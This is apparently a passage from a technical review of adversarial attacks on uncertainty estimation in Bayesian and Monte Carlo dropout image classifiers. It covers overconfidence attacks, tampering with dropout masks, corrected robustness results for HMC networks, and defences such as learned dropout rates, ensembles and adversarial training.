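Overconfidence attacks are especially useful against systems that use uncertainty to reject out-of-distribution inputs. A picture of a shoe has no correct label in a digit classifier, so an attacker can succeed by making the classifier confident in any of the ten digits.

Feng and colleagues tested this with the dropout networks from the previous section. They kept the rejection rule, but replaced the adversarial half of the test set with unfamiliar images and counted every prediction on those as wrong. They attacked only the unfamiliar images, aiming to lower the entropy, and used ten dropout masks per step. The table gives the average selective accuracy.

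| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | No attack | Random noise | Fast gradient | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 83.9% | 83.8% | 55.2% | 20.0% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 77.1% | 78.3% | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 77.5% | 78.2% | 75.3% | 15.3% |

Without an attack, dropout uncertainty separated the two kinds of image well, and on MNIST it nearly reached the best possible score of about 85%. PGD reversed this, so the networks rejected familiar images first. On CIFAR-10, the score was the 15.3% expected from the worst possible detector, so almost every altered house number had lower entropy than almost every ordinary photograph. Random noise of similar size had little effect, so the damage came from the direction of the change.

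The fast gradient method barely affected the CIFAR-10 network, so testing only that attack would have made the detector seem robust. Feng and colleagues left the familiar images unaltered because the attack had already succeeded. An attacker who could also raise the uncertainty of familiar images would have an even easier task.

Other Bayesian approximations have the same weakness. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks on the predictive entropy of a digit classifier trained with variational inference. Small changes to the input images shifted the entropy enough to make it unreliable for telling MNIST digits from images in notMNIST, which contains no digits.

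All these attacks start from a given image and use gradients. Gal and Smith instead searched the "holes" in their two-dimensional map of digit images for unrecognisable images that a dropout network classifies confidently. The attacker builds such a map by training an autoencoder on similar images, then measures the target network's uncertainty about the image at each point of a grid. Among the points with low mutual information, the attacker picks those furthest from any training image.

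The search needs no gradients or weights, but it needs the network's uncertainty for every query. A service that returned only labels would not provide this, but class probabilities would be enough even without a reported mutual information, because an averaged prediction with low entropy must also have low mutual information. If the service ran a single random pass per query, the attacker could send each image many times and calculate how much the predictions disagree.

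Gal and Smith counted an attempt as a success if the network gave a nonsense image a probability above 0.9. Their search succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 60% for the fast gradient method. They generated only 15 images, so the difference amounts to two or three images and doesn't establish which attack is better. The search can also only produce images the autoencoder can generate, and it cannot disguise a particular image. It would be most useful against an unmonitored automatic system, since a person would see at once that the images were nonsense.

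### Raising the uncertainty

Researchers have studied underconfidence attacks less. Galil and El-Yaniv's method includes one, because it lowers confidence in correct predictions, but they do not report that effect separately. Ledda and colleagues left such attacks for future work.

Two studies of other networks suggest that underconfidence is harder to cause than overconfidence. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses a score that is zero for a well-calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. PGD raised the score to 0.85 with a budget of only 0.02. An attack designed to cause underconfidence produced negative scores, but they were closer to zero. Overconfidence is easier to cause because taking probability away from the correct label lowers accuracy and leaves more probability for a confident wrong answer.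 *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports a similar difference for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Overconfidence attacks raised confidence to nearly 1, whereas successful underconfidence attacks left it well above 1/C, the lowest possible value with C classes.

However, an attacker who wants to overload reviewers only needs to push predictions just past the review threshold, not all the way to that minimum. The required change may be small if the threshold is strict.

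Raising dropout uncertainty can also change the label. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples*, replaced the loss in the fast gradient method with the softmax variance V over 50 dropout passes:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ V(x))

An attacker can alter an image to increase its dropout variance without knowing the true label. This attack was proposed on the reasoning that high variance marks regions with little training data, where the network is likely to be wrong. Dropout variance is an unreliable guide to such regions, but the attack can still work because increasing the variance tends to move an image towards a decision boundary, and another step may take it across. This happens because the highest possible variance of a class probability occurs when its average is 0.5, which in a two-class problem is exactly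 at the boundary.

Tuna and colleagues also made an iterative version that stops when the predicted label changes, and a hybrid that adds a step along the loss gradient to each step along the variance gradient. The table gives the share of initially correctly classified images that each attack made the network misclassify.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.15 | FashionMNIST, ε = 0.05 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.2/255 |
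|---|---|---|---|
| One step, loss | 47.3% | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| One step, variance | 47.8% | 62.7% | 69.8% |
| Iterative, loss | 82.6% | 82.9% | 88.1% |
| Iterative, variance | 75.7% | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Iterative, hybrid | 85.4% | 89.9% | 90.0% |

Attacks that increased the variance worked about as well as attacks that increased the loss, and the two gradients often point in similar directions. For one digit that Tuna and colleagues examined, the gradients had the same sign at 693 of 784 pixels. This makes the hybrid attack's advantage harder to interpret. Where the signs agree, the hybrid moves a pixel twice as far in each step, so some of its extra success may come from larger steps rather than from the information in the variance.

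An image that has just crossed the boundary this way usually has high uncertainty, which a detector could notice. Tuna and colleagues therefore tried lowering the variance once the label had changed. This reduced the success rate to 65.1% on MNIST, 71.6% on FashionMNIST and 81.1% on CIFAR-10. They explain that the variance can peak beyond the boundary. If an image has crossed the boundary but not reached that peak, lowering its variance moves it back to its original class. An attacker would avoid this problem by minimising the probability of the original label while lowering the variance.

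### Tampering with the network or its masks

Someone who controls the network can change its uncertainty without altering any inputs. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) proves that they can choose weights that change the confidence in a selected region of inputs and leave all other outputs unchanged. A lender could, for instance, make its network uncertain about applicants from one district, then refuse them loans and present the refusals as caution.

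Training with dropout gives attackers another opportunity, because few people check the random numbers it relies on. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) considers a company that pays a cloud provider to train its network. The attacker might be a rogue employee of the provider, or someone who has slipped a corrupted dropout function into a software library. The attacker can choose which units to drop, but cannot change the training data or the rest of the program. Although the choice of units is no longer random, the function still drops the expected number and rescales the others correctly, so checks on its inputs and outputs find nothing wrong.

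Simple departures from randomness may do little harm. When Yuan and colleagues always dropped the first half of the examples in each batch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 82.8% to 79.4%. Under some of the more deliberate choices, the network learned almost nothing, and its accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was 10% to 12%, about the same as guessing. Others targeted one class and reduced its recall, the share of its members that the network recognises, to at most 0.5%.

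The least conspicuous attacks reduced a class's precision, the share of predictions of that class that are correct. On CIFAR-100, precision for the target class fell from 81.7% to 47.1% with no loss of overall accuracy, so a company that checked only overall accuracy would not notice. A content filter attacked this way could label many offensive images "harmless".

The attack by Yuan and colleagues matters for Monte Carlo dropout because the Bayesian derivation assumes that training draws each mask at random with a known keep probability. They did not study Monte Carlo dropout, however, and their networks made predictions with dropout off. Monte Carlo dropout also needs random masks at prediction. If a faulty or corrupted function returned the same mask every time, every pass would give the same output for a given input, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty would be zero for all inputs.

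To prevent tampering, Yuan and colleagues propose generating the random numbers inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that other software on the machine cannot alter. The environment would sign the numbers, and the training program would check each signature before using them. Another option is a verifiable random function, whose proof lets someone check later whether the numbers were generated correctly. Testing each class separately may expose the damage, but it cannot easily show whether an attack, a bug or poor data caused it.

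Signed random numbers protect against an attacker who controls only the randomness. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their own implementation took about as much effort as modifying the training software, and someone who can modify that software might also be able to remove the signature check.

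## Whether more accurate Bayesian inference would resist attack

Dropout might fail against attackers because it approximates the posterior badly, or because even the exact posterior gives little protection. If the approximation is the problem, better inference methods should help. They did on the map of digit images, where HMC was uncertain in the "holes" that dropout had missed. But under a well-designed attack, networks sampled with HMC lose nearly all their accuracy, although their uncertainty is harder to manipulate than dropout's.

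### A theorem about ideal networks

Gal and Smith proved that an ideal Bayesian network has no adversarial examples. They count an input as adversarial only if the network labels it confidently and it is either a nonsense image or an altered image whose label differs from the original's. If there are two classes and "confident" means a probability above 0.9, an altered image that gets the wrong label with probability 0.85 is not adversarial, because the network can decline to classify it.

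The theorem has two conditions:

- Invariance: the network's output stays the same under every change that leaves the true label alone, such as shifting a digit sideways. The network also classifies every training image correctly and with certainty, so it does the same for every shifted copy.
- Rising uncertainty: each training image and each of its copies has a small ball around it in which the network stays confident. Outside all the balls, mutual information is above 0.325, the entropy of the prediction (0.9, 0.1).

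The proof relies on the network's output being continuous and giving the correct label a probability of 1 at each training image. That probability must therefore stay above 0.9 within some ball around the image, so an altered image inside the ball keeps its correct label. Outside the balls, mutual information exceeds 0.325. Predictive entropy is at least as large as mutual information, so neither class can have a probability above 0.9, and the network is not confident there.

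Without invariance, a network could satisfy the theorem by rejecting everything except its training images. In Gal and Smith's example, two classes of points lie on two concentric spheres. If rotation doesn't change the network's output, one training point from each sphere is enough for it to classify all the others. Nobody can list all the changes to a photograph that shouldn't affect the output, but Gal and Smith argue that a low error rate on new images shows that a network is invariant to many of them.

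The condition of rising uncertainty already contains most of the conclusion, since it rules out confident predictions everywhere except in balls where the network is right. The proof also does not depend on Bayesian inference. Gal and Smith point out that a nearest-neighbour classifier meets the condition if it rejects any input too far from a training example. They also say they have not shown that an ideal Bayesian network exists. They add that in some Gaussian processes uncertainty would rise too slowly or not at all.

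The condition would be hard for real networks to meet. An L∞ budget of 0.1 lets an attacker move a 784-pixel image by an L2 distance of up to 2.8, and two people's handwritten 7s usually differ by much more. The uncertainty would have to rise steeply over a short distance in the attacker's direction, yet stay low over the longer distances between genuine 7s. The theorem doesn't explain why the exact posterior of an ordinary network would behave like this, so only experiments can settle whether it does.

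### An attack on a network sampled with HMC

Gal and Smith ran such an experiment on their artificial digits, 0s, 1s and 4s generated from a two-dimensional map. They sampled the weights of a small convolutional network with HMC and attacked it with the momentum iterative method. As a control, they added random noise of the same size to the images. The table gives the share of labels that changed and the average predictive entropy, which cannot exceed 1.10 with three classes.

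| | HMC, attack | HMC, noise | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed, ε = 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Labels changed, ε = 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |
| Entropy, ε = 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Entropy, ε = 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The attack did only slightly better than noise against the HMC network. At the larger budget, it left the ordinary network confidently wrong but made the HMC network less certain. However, harmless noise at ε = 0.2 changed 23% of the HMC network's labels, compared with 3% of the ordinary network's. The HMC network's entropy was almost as high on noisy images as on attacked ones, so a detector based on entropy would have rejected many of both.

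The attack was probably weaker than it could have been. At each step the attacker computed the gradient from one new HMC sample instead of averaging over several. Gal and Smith chose the momentum method because it works with noisy gradients and had fooled ensembles. Momentum carries over part of each step, which does average over the samples to some extent. However, networks drawn from a posterior may differ more than dropout masks of a single network do, so one sample may give a poor estimate of the average gradient. The attacker also did not try to lower the uncertainty.

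### Gradients that cancel out

Another argument for Bayesian networks concerns the gradient that attackers follow. Suppose one pixel is black in every training image, so the data don't determine how the network should respond to it. Raising this pixel from 0 to 1 might add 4 to the correct label's lead over the other label in one plausible network and subtract 4 in another, equally plausible one. If the lead starts at 3, it falls to −1 in the second network, which then misclassifies the image.

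The average of the two networks' predictions is more robust. Before the change, both networks give the correct label a probability of 0.95. Afterwards, the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.27. Their average is 0.63, so the averaged prediction is still correct. Mutual information rises from 0 to 0.36, which a detector could flag. At the original image, the two networks' gradients for this pixel are equal and opposite, so they average to zero and don't show an attacker which way to change it.

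*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to whole images. It assumes the data manifold is a smooth surface. A network that fits every point on the surface perfectly has zero loss everywhere on it, so the gradient of the loss can only point away from the surface. The paper shows that for any such network, another one fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient at a given point. If the prior favours neither, the two gradients cancel in the posterior average.

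The earlier claim that gradients cancel when averaged over the posterior requires unlimited training data, a network large enough to represent all the functions being averaged, an uninformative prior and an exact posterior. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) call this claim a conjecture and prove it for infinitely wide networks with Gaussian priors. Such networks are equivalent to Gaussian processes, so the researchers could calculate the average gradient. The part of that gradient pointing away from the surface the data lie on cancels for a training set of any size. The part along the surface still vanishes only if the network fits the data well.

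The proof also assumes that the surface is flat. Digit images do not meet this assumption. If they did, the pixel average of two digit images would also be a digit image, but it usually looks like neither digit. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately on curved surfaces, because the prediction at a point often depends mainly on nearby training examples.

One test of the cancellation used a regression problem in which the two inputs were always equal, so the data lay on a line. With 512 hidden units, the average gradient at right angles to the line was 0.123 for an ordinary network and between 0.013 and 0.048 for networks sampled with HMC, depending on the assumed noise. For an ordinary network with 16 units it was 0.434, so greater width also helps ordinary networks.

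Even perfect cancellation would make the gradient zero only on the surface, and Bortolussi and colleagues found non-zero gradients away from it that an attacker could use. PGD usually starts from a random point near the original image, and that point will almost certainly be off the surface. The cancellation is also incomplete when a defender averages a limited number of networks. With 100 independent samples, the leftover gradient is about a tenth the size of a single network's, and an attacker who has the same 100 networks can calculate it exactly. Its small size doesn't help the defender much, because the fast gradient method and PGD use only its sign.

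Where the cancellation holds, it protects the average prediction and has little to do with uncertainty. In regression, a Gaussian process's average prediction is the same function that kernel ridge regression, a non-Bayesian method, fits to the data. A defender could therefore get this protection without any uncertainty estimate.

### Errors behind the reported robustness

The experiments seemed to support the theory strongly. Carbone et al. and Bortolussi et al. reported that Bayesian networks kept well over 90% accuracy on MNIST under attack. Feng et al. corrected the published code and attacked the networks again with a budget of 0.3. The table gives the accuracy under attack.

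| Inference method | Attack | Reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Fast gradient | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | Fast gradient | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

In the reported figures, PGD did slightly less damage than a single gradient step, which was a warning sign. The HMC network had a clean accuracy of 95.89%, and neither attack seemed to affect the network.

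The main problem was that the networks produced very large logits, which caused the softmax to round its probabilities to exactly 0 or 1. If the correct label leads by 200, for example, the other label's probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient is then also zero, and the attack stops. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while making the adversarial images, which turns a lead of 200 into a lead of 2 and a probability of 0.88. They then tested the images on the original networks. The old code had also applied the softmax twice and averaged the gradients of separate losses instead of using the gradient of the average prediction's loss.

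The gradients had vanished largely because of rounding, not because the gradients of different networks cancelled out. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem, but they say it doesn't seem to explain what happens in real networks, which are far from its limit. They found similar errors in code from Wicker and colleagues, where an HMC network had kept 40% accuracy on FashionMNIST at a budget of 0.1. In Feng and colleagues' own tests, accuracy was around 6%.

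Some of the results in favour of Bayesian networks used smaller budgets. With a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, Bortolussi and colleagues reported that 86.4% of images resisted PGD with HMC, compared with 33.4% with an ordinary network. The corrected table does not cover this budget, but Feng and colleagues' own experiments at smaller budgets showed no marked advantage for Bayesian networks. Bortolussi and colleagues also found HMC more robust to ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from small changes in the network's output. This is evidence against the idea that only the gradient computation had failed, but rounding could defeat ZOO too, because outputs fixed at 0 or 1 do not respond to small changes in the input.

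### What HMC adds to detection

Feng and colleagues also trained their own HMC networks, with about 100,000 parameters each. PGD reduced their accuracy to 0.57% on MNIST and 6.73% on FashionMNIST, about the same as for dropout and slightly lower than for ordinary networks. They cite a 2021 thesis by Arno Blaas that also found no difference in robustness between HMC and ordinary networks on these datasets.

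HMC did better at detection. The table compares its average selective accuracy with that of two kinds of variational inference. The mean-field method gives each weight its own mean and variance, while the function-space method works with a distribution over the network's outputs. In the last two rows, the attacker starts with unfamiliar images and alters them to lower the network's uncertainty.

| Test | HMC | Mean-field | Function-space |
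|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 63.2% | 35.3% | 38.8% |
| MNIST, PGD+ | 60.2% | 20.3% | 17.5% |
| FashionMNIST, PGD | 47.7% | 30.7% | 30.9% |
| FashionMNIST, PGD+ | 41.3% | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| MNIST, unfamiliar images | 47.2% | 18.0% | 15.5% |
| FashionMNIST, unfamiliar images | 45.1% | 16.8% | 15.2% |

HMC had the highest score in every row and also beat dropout, which never reached 33% in these tests. Poor inference therefore explains part of dropout's failure as a detector. But random rejection scores 50%, and HMC exceeded that only on attacked MNIST digits. Its best score, 63.2%, is well below the roughly 85% that a perfect detector would get.

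HMC's advantage may not be entirely due to better inference. To save memory, Feng and colleagues trained the HMC network on only 10,000 digits, and a network with less data should be more uncertain. The attacker used ten posterior samples per step, but HMC had produced a fixed set of 100 networks, and using them all might have lowered the scores further.

It is also unclear how accurate this version of HMC was. Feng and colleagues discarded 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 steps of size 0.001 between samples. If the sampler used the standard momentum, with a variance of 1, a weight that the data do not constrain would move by only about 0.02 between samples and about 0.2 over the whole set. The 100 networks may therefore have been too similar to represent the posterior fairly. By comparison, Foong and colleagues drew 250,000 samples for a much smaller network. Networks sampled in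 a longer run might detect attacks better. Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger HMC networks are robust, because sampling them takes a supercomputer.

### Attacks on exact posteriors

The posterior of a Bayesian linear regression can be calculated exactly, so there is no sampling error to worry about. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* covers several such cases. If the average coefficients are −1 and 2, an attacker can change the prediction by 0.45 by moving the inputs an L2 distance of 0.2 in the most effective direction. More data would make the coefficients more certain but would not make the prediction less sensitive to its inputs. On a dataset of California house prices, the attacker tried to push each prediction to twice the average price. A change of size 0.2 reduced the typical distance to that target from 2.27 to 0.36.

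Uncertainty need not reveal such an attack. In another example, a winery reports false measurements to a rating agency, which uses a small neural network sampled with a self-tuning form of HMC. A change of size 0.5 raised the wine's predicted value from 1.4 to the winery's target of 3. More accurate inference cannot correct the false measurements, and the prediction may be right for a wine that really had them. If such wines are common in the training data, the network's uncertainty should also be low.

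Exact inference made it harder for an attacker to raise the uncertainty. In a linear model fitted to ten examples, the attacker tried to quadruple the prediction's variance at a point among the training data. Even a change of size 1 was not enough, because the exact variance is low throughout that region and the attacker would have had to move the point well outside it.

Bayes's rule weighs each setting of the weights by how well it explains the unaltered training data, so it does not directly favour settings that resist attack. In linear regression with coefficients θ, an attacker with an L2 budget δ can raise the size of the error to

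|y − θᵀx| + δ‖θ‖

If the original error is 0.1, the coefficients are −1 and 2, and δ is 0.2, the worst-case error is 0.55 and the squared error rises thirtyfold. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) puts this worst-case error into the loss and derives a "robust posterior" from it. On real and synthetic data, the robust posterior withstood attacks better than the exact Bayesian posterior.

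## Proposed repairs and their measured effect

Adversarial training trains the network on inputs with the worst changes an attacker could make, and it has the best record of any defence against adversarial examples. Two other repairs need less computation, and they keep the ordinary training examples but change how dropout is used. The network can learn its dropout rates during training, or the defender can train several dropout networks and combine the predictions from all their forward passes.

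### Learning the dropout rate

A fixed dropout rate keeps the passes disagreeing however much data arrive, and searching for a better one takes a full training run per trial. The combinations also multiply if every layer has its own rate. *Concrete Dropout* gives a loss that trains the rates along with the weights. With pᵢ as the keep probability for layer i, it is

loss = average of −log p(yₙ | xₙ, ω̂ₙ) + (1/N) Σᵢ [ (pᵢ l² / 2) ‖Mᵢ‖² − Kᵢ H(pᵢ) ]

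H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here Kᵢ is the number of units feeding into layer i, and the other symbols mean the same as in the ordinary dropout loss. The new term contains H(pᵢ), the entropy of one mask entry. This entropy is constant when the dropout rate is fixed, so Gal and Ghahramani could leave it out. When the rate can change, the entropy term stops the network from improving its fit by switching dropout off.

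The entropy is highest at p = 0.5, so the entropy term pushes each layer towards dropping half its units. The first term favours dropping fewer, because missing units make the labels harder to predict. Dividing by N weakens the entropy term as the dataset grows, so the dropout rates should fall.

A mask entry jumps between 0 and 1, which gives gradient descent no way to work out how a small change in the rate would affect the loss. The method therefore replaces each entry with a continuous number:

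z = sigmoid( [ log(p / (1 − p)) + log(u / (1 − u)) ] / t )

The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, u is a random number from that range, and t is a constant, set to 0.1 in the published code. With a keep probability of 0.8, z is within 0.05 of 0 or 1 about 90% of the time, so it acts much like an ordinary mask entry but changes smoothly with p.

In one test, *Concrete Dropout* trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on noisy points from a straight line. With ten points, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the predictions varied less between passes. Uncertainty should fall as data is added, but these rates are still high for a network trained on 10,000 points from a line.

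The width of the network may explain this. The entropy term is weighted by K/N, which is about 0.1 for a hidden layer of 1,024 units and 10,000 examples, but only 0.0001 for a network with one weight. Learning the dropout rate made the one-weight network far too certain after ten examples, and it could leave a very wide network too uncertain after thousands.

Learning the dropout rate changed accuracy and calibration little on real data. Compared with networks using hand-tuned rates, networks with learned rates assigned a higher log-probability to held-out answers on four of nine regression datasets and a lower one on the other five. In a task that involved labeling every pixel of a road scene, learned rates raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 67.2% to 67.4% and improved calibration somewhat. The clearest benefit is that engineers no longer have to search for a rate.

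On the regression datasets, the learned dropout rate for the inputs fell almost to zero. That should help, because Foong and colleagues proved that dropout on the inputs prevents even a deep network from being uncertain in the right places. But the learned rate is the same for every input, so it can change the overall level of uncertainty without reflecting where data are missing.

### Recent results with learned and tuned rates

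Chavare used learned dropout rates for the crash simulations and compared the dropout network with a deep ensemble of ten networks trained separately without dropout. The uncertainty band extended two standard deviations either side of the average prediction, so it should have contained the true displacement at about 95% of time steps.

| | Dropout with learned rates | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|
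| Average error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Time steps inside the band | 100% | 42.2% |
| Average width of the band | 13.75 mm | 7.65 mm |
| Training runs | 1 | 10 |

The ensemble was more accurate but badly overconfident. On two of the five test crashes, nearly all its networks made the same mistake, so the bands were only 2.4 mm and 3.7 mm wide and missed the true displacement at about 95% of time steps. On the other three, one badly trained network widened the bands to 10–11 mm. Without that network, coverage would probably have been even lower.

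Chavare concludes that dropout gave the only trustworthy uncertainty estimates in the comparison. Its band contained the truth, but the band's width was a poor guide to the size of the error, with a correlation of about 0.03 across the five crashes. The narrowest band belonged to a crash with an above-average error, and the most accurate prediction had the third-widest band.

The comparison also provides little evidence about the benefit of learning the rates. The rates all started at 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143, and there was no network with a fixed rate of 0.10 to compare against. The entropy term had a fixed weight of 0.001 instead of one that shrinks as the number of examples grows, so if the engineer added more simulations, the rates would not necessarily fall as they should.

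Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, returned to searching for dropout rates, this time with three automatic methods. On heart scans, with image features from a ResNet50, the best calibrated result cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 1.97 to 0.80 percentage points. The share of predictions that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain rose from 94.3% to 98.2%.

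The search also adjusted the widths of two layers, and the training goal changed too, so the improvement can't all be credited to the two dropout rates. On the same heart scans, one search produced rates of 0.24 and 0.49 and another produced 0.15 and 0.12, yet the share of predictions that were suitably certain or uncertain differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Good calibration on familiar data apparently doesn't require one particular pair of rates. Asgharnezhad and colleagues did not test unfamiliar inputs or attacks.

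### Several dropout networks instead of one

The passes through one dropout network are variations of a single explanation of the data. Training the network again from a different random start can produce another, and the two may disagree where the data are missing. When a defender pools the passes of several networks, their variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each network + variance between the networks' average predictions

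Mutual information divides in the same way. Suppose every pass through one network gives a nonsense image the probabilities (0.95, 0.05), and every pass through another gives it (0.05, 0.95). Each network alone has a mutual information of zero, but pooling their passes raises it to 0.495, which fills the "hole" in the dropout uncertainty. If both networks had given the same label the higher probability, the hole would remain.

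Djupskås and colleagues pooled dropout networks trained from different random starts on their wavy curve. The uncertainty now rose in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, much as it did for the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network. Pooled networks trained without dropout matched those two even more closely.

This may be because dropout's variance adds to the variance between networks. Suppose dropout contributes a variance of 0.04 everywhere, while the variance between networks is 0.0025 near the data and 0.09 in the gap. The total standard deviation rises from 0.21 near the data to 0.36 in the gap. Without dropout it would rise from 0.05 to 0.30, which is a much clearer warning. In this experiment the useful disagreement came from the networks' different starting points, and dropout partly masked it.

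However, dropout did seem to help on the map of digit images, where Gal and Smith found that an ensemble of dropout networks had fewer holes than an ensemble of ordinary networks. They also attacked dropout networks trained on MNIST with the momentum iterative method. At a budget of 0.1, the attack changed 37% of labels for a single dropout network and 26% for an ensemble of four. At 0.175, it changed 91% for the single network and 79% for the ensemble, so most of the protection was lost at a budget well below the 0.3 that researchers usually use for MNIST.

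Their test on photographs of cats and dogs used a variant of VGG13 with learned dropout rates. With mutual information as the detector's score, the AUC rose from 0.63 for one network to 0.77 for five. For attacks that changed the label, it rose from 0.61 to 0.74. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the improvement from 0.63 to 0.77 would raise the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-positive rate from about 12% to 27%.

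These figures may be unreliable, because the experiment followed the set-up of Smith and Gal's earlier test, in which Feng and colleagues found three errors. Feng and colleagues did not re-examine the ensemble experiment, so it is unclear whether it has the same errors. The batch normalisation error would matter only if the VGG13 variant included batch normalisation, which the original VGG13 did not. Applying the softmax twice would probably matter little, since there are again only two classes. The clipping of the noisy images is a greater concern, because it could have raised the AUC for both the single network and the ensemble. Only a corrected rerun would show how much of the difference between them remains.

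The gain, if real, was measured against an attack designed only to change the label. An attacker who knows about the ensemble can average gradients over its networks as well as its dropout masks, and can lower the mutual information directly. Training five networks takes five times the computation, but the defender can keep the total number of passes the same by dividing them among the networks.

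### Narrowing the range an attacker can reach

Adversarial training aims to keep a network's predictions stable when an attacker changes the input, and this can also stabilise its uncertainty. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, measured the effect with the uncertainty span, the range of uncertainty an attacker can reach within the budget. With entropy H as the measure, it is

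span(x) = max H(x + δ) − min H(x + δ), over all changes with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If an attacker can lower an image's entropy to 0.1 or raise it to 1.6, the span is 1.5. Attacks that reverse the ranking of predictions or overload reviewers work by raising or lowering uncertainty, so a narrow span limits both.

In a two-class problem, entropy is highest at the decision boundary. Adversarial training makes it harder to push images that far, which limits how much an attacker can raise their entropy. The argument about lowering it is less direct. Suppose an image truly belongs to class A with probability z, and an attacker can move the network's prediction by β in either direction. Ledda and colleagues show that the adversarial loss is then lowest when the network predicts

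α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network should predict 0.74 instead of 0.9, which raises its entropy from 0.33 to 0.57. Adversarial training thus makes the network less confident, so an attacker starts further from the low entropy that would make a wrong prediction look safe. The result assumes two classes, unlimited data and a training process that has reached equilibrium. It doesn't prove that the span must shrink, because that depends on how far an attacker can lower the entropy from its new starting point.

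Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, by attacking 8,000 images from each dataset with 150 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the average span was between 0.335 and 0.920 for 14 of the 15 networks, compared with a maximum possible entropy of 2.30. They marked the remaining result, 0.149, as unreliable because that network's design is known to obstruct gradients. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the spans were between 1.35 and 2.27, compared with a maximum of 6.91.

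They also tested whether entropy could separate CIFAR-10 photographs from unfamiliar images that an attacker had altered to look familiar. Some of these came from CIFAR-100 classes that resemble those in CIFAR-10, and others were handwritten digits. The table gives the AUC before and after an attack with a budget of 8/255, along with each network's accuracy under ordinary attacks.

| Network | Accuracy under attack | Average span | Similar classes, AUC | Digits, AUC |
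|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67.7% | 0.347 | 0.816 → 0.651 | 0.602 → 0.541 |
| B | 70.7% | 0.374 | 0.836 → 0.674 | 0.651 → 0.589 |
| C | 67.3% | 0.380 | 0.823 → 0.655 | 0.668 → 0.599 |
| D | 66.1% | 0.555 | 0.830 → 0.676 | 0.777 → 0.745 |
| E | 66.6% | 0.560 | 0.818 → 0.642 | 0.724 → 0.635 |
| F | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.840 → 0.348 | 0.943 → 0.914 |

The attack weakened detection in five of the networks but did not reverse it. The dropout networks that Feng and colleagues attacked with the same budget did much worse, giving nearly every altered house number lower entropy than the ordinary photographs. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two tests used different unfamiliar images and measures, and the new experiments included no undefended networks.

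A narrow span is also not enough to make uncertainty useful. Networks A, B and C had the narrowest spans in the table but were poor at recognising digits as unfamiliar even before the attack. The smallest span that Ledda and colleagues considered reliable, 0.335, belonged to a small network whose confidence on clean images was about 39 percentage points below its accuracy. An attacker could not change its uncertainty much, but a user would have received many unnecessary warnings. On ImageNet, half the networks became overconfident under attack despite their training.

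Adversarial training also takes much more computation than ordinary training, since the defender has to attack the training images at every step. With a ten-step attack, each update takes roughly eleven times as many gradient computations. But it does keep more predicted labels correct under attack. The best CIFAR-10 network in the study classified 71.1% of attacked images correctly, compared with 4.2% for the undefended dropout networks at the same attack budget.

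Other changes to the training loss have not held up as well. Zhang and colleagues proposed a penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust, but they tested it with an attack that computed each gradient from one randomly chosen network instead of from the average prediction. When Feng and colleagues corrected the attack, accuracy on MNIST fell to 0.04% at a perturbation budget of 0.3.

### Training the uncertainty directly

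A prior network learns from examples when its output should be uncertain. It outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities in one pass, whereas Monte Carlo dropout needs repeated passes. Training makes this distribution narrow for ordinary images and flat for a separate set of unfamiliar ones. The defender has to choose unfamiliar images that represent the inputs the network will later receive.

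Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, added a form of adversarial training to prior networks and tested them against attacks designed to change the predicted label and avoid detection. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, these attacks needed more computation than they did against ordinary adversarial training or Monte Carlo dropout, which delays an attacker but doesn't stop one. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked the uncertainty estimates of prior networks and related models. The estimates no longer reliably identified wrong predictions, adversarial examples or unfamiliar inputs, and adversarial training helped only slightly.

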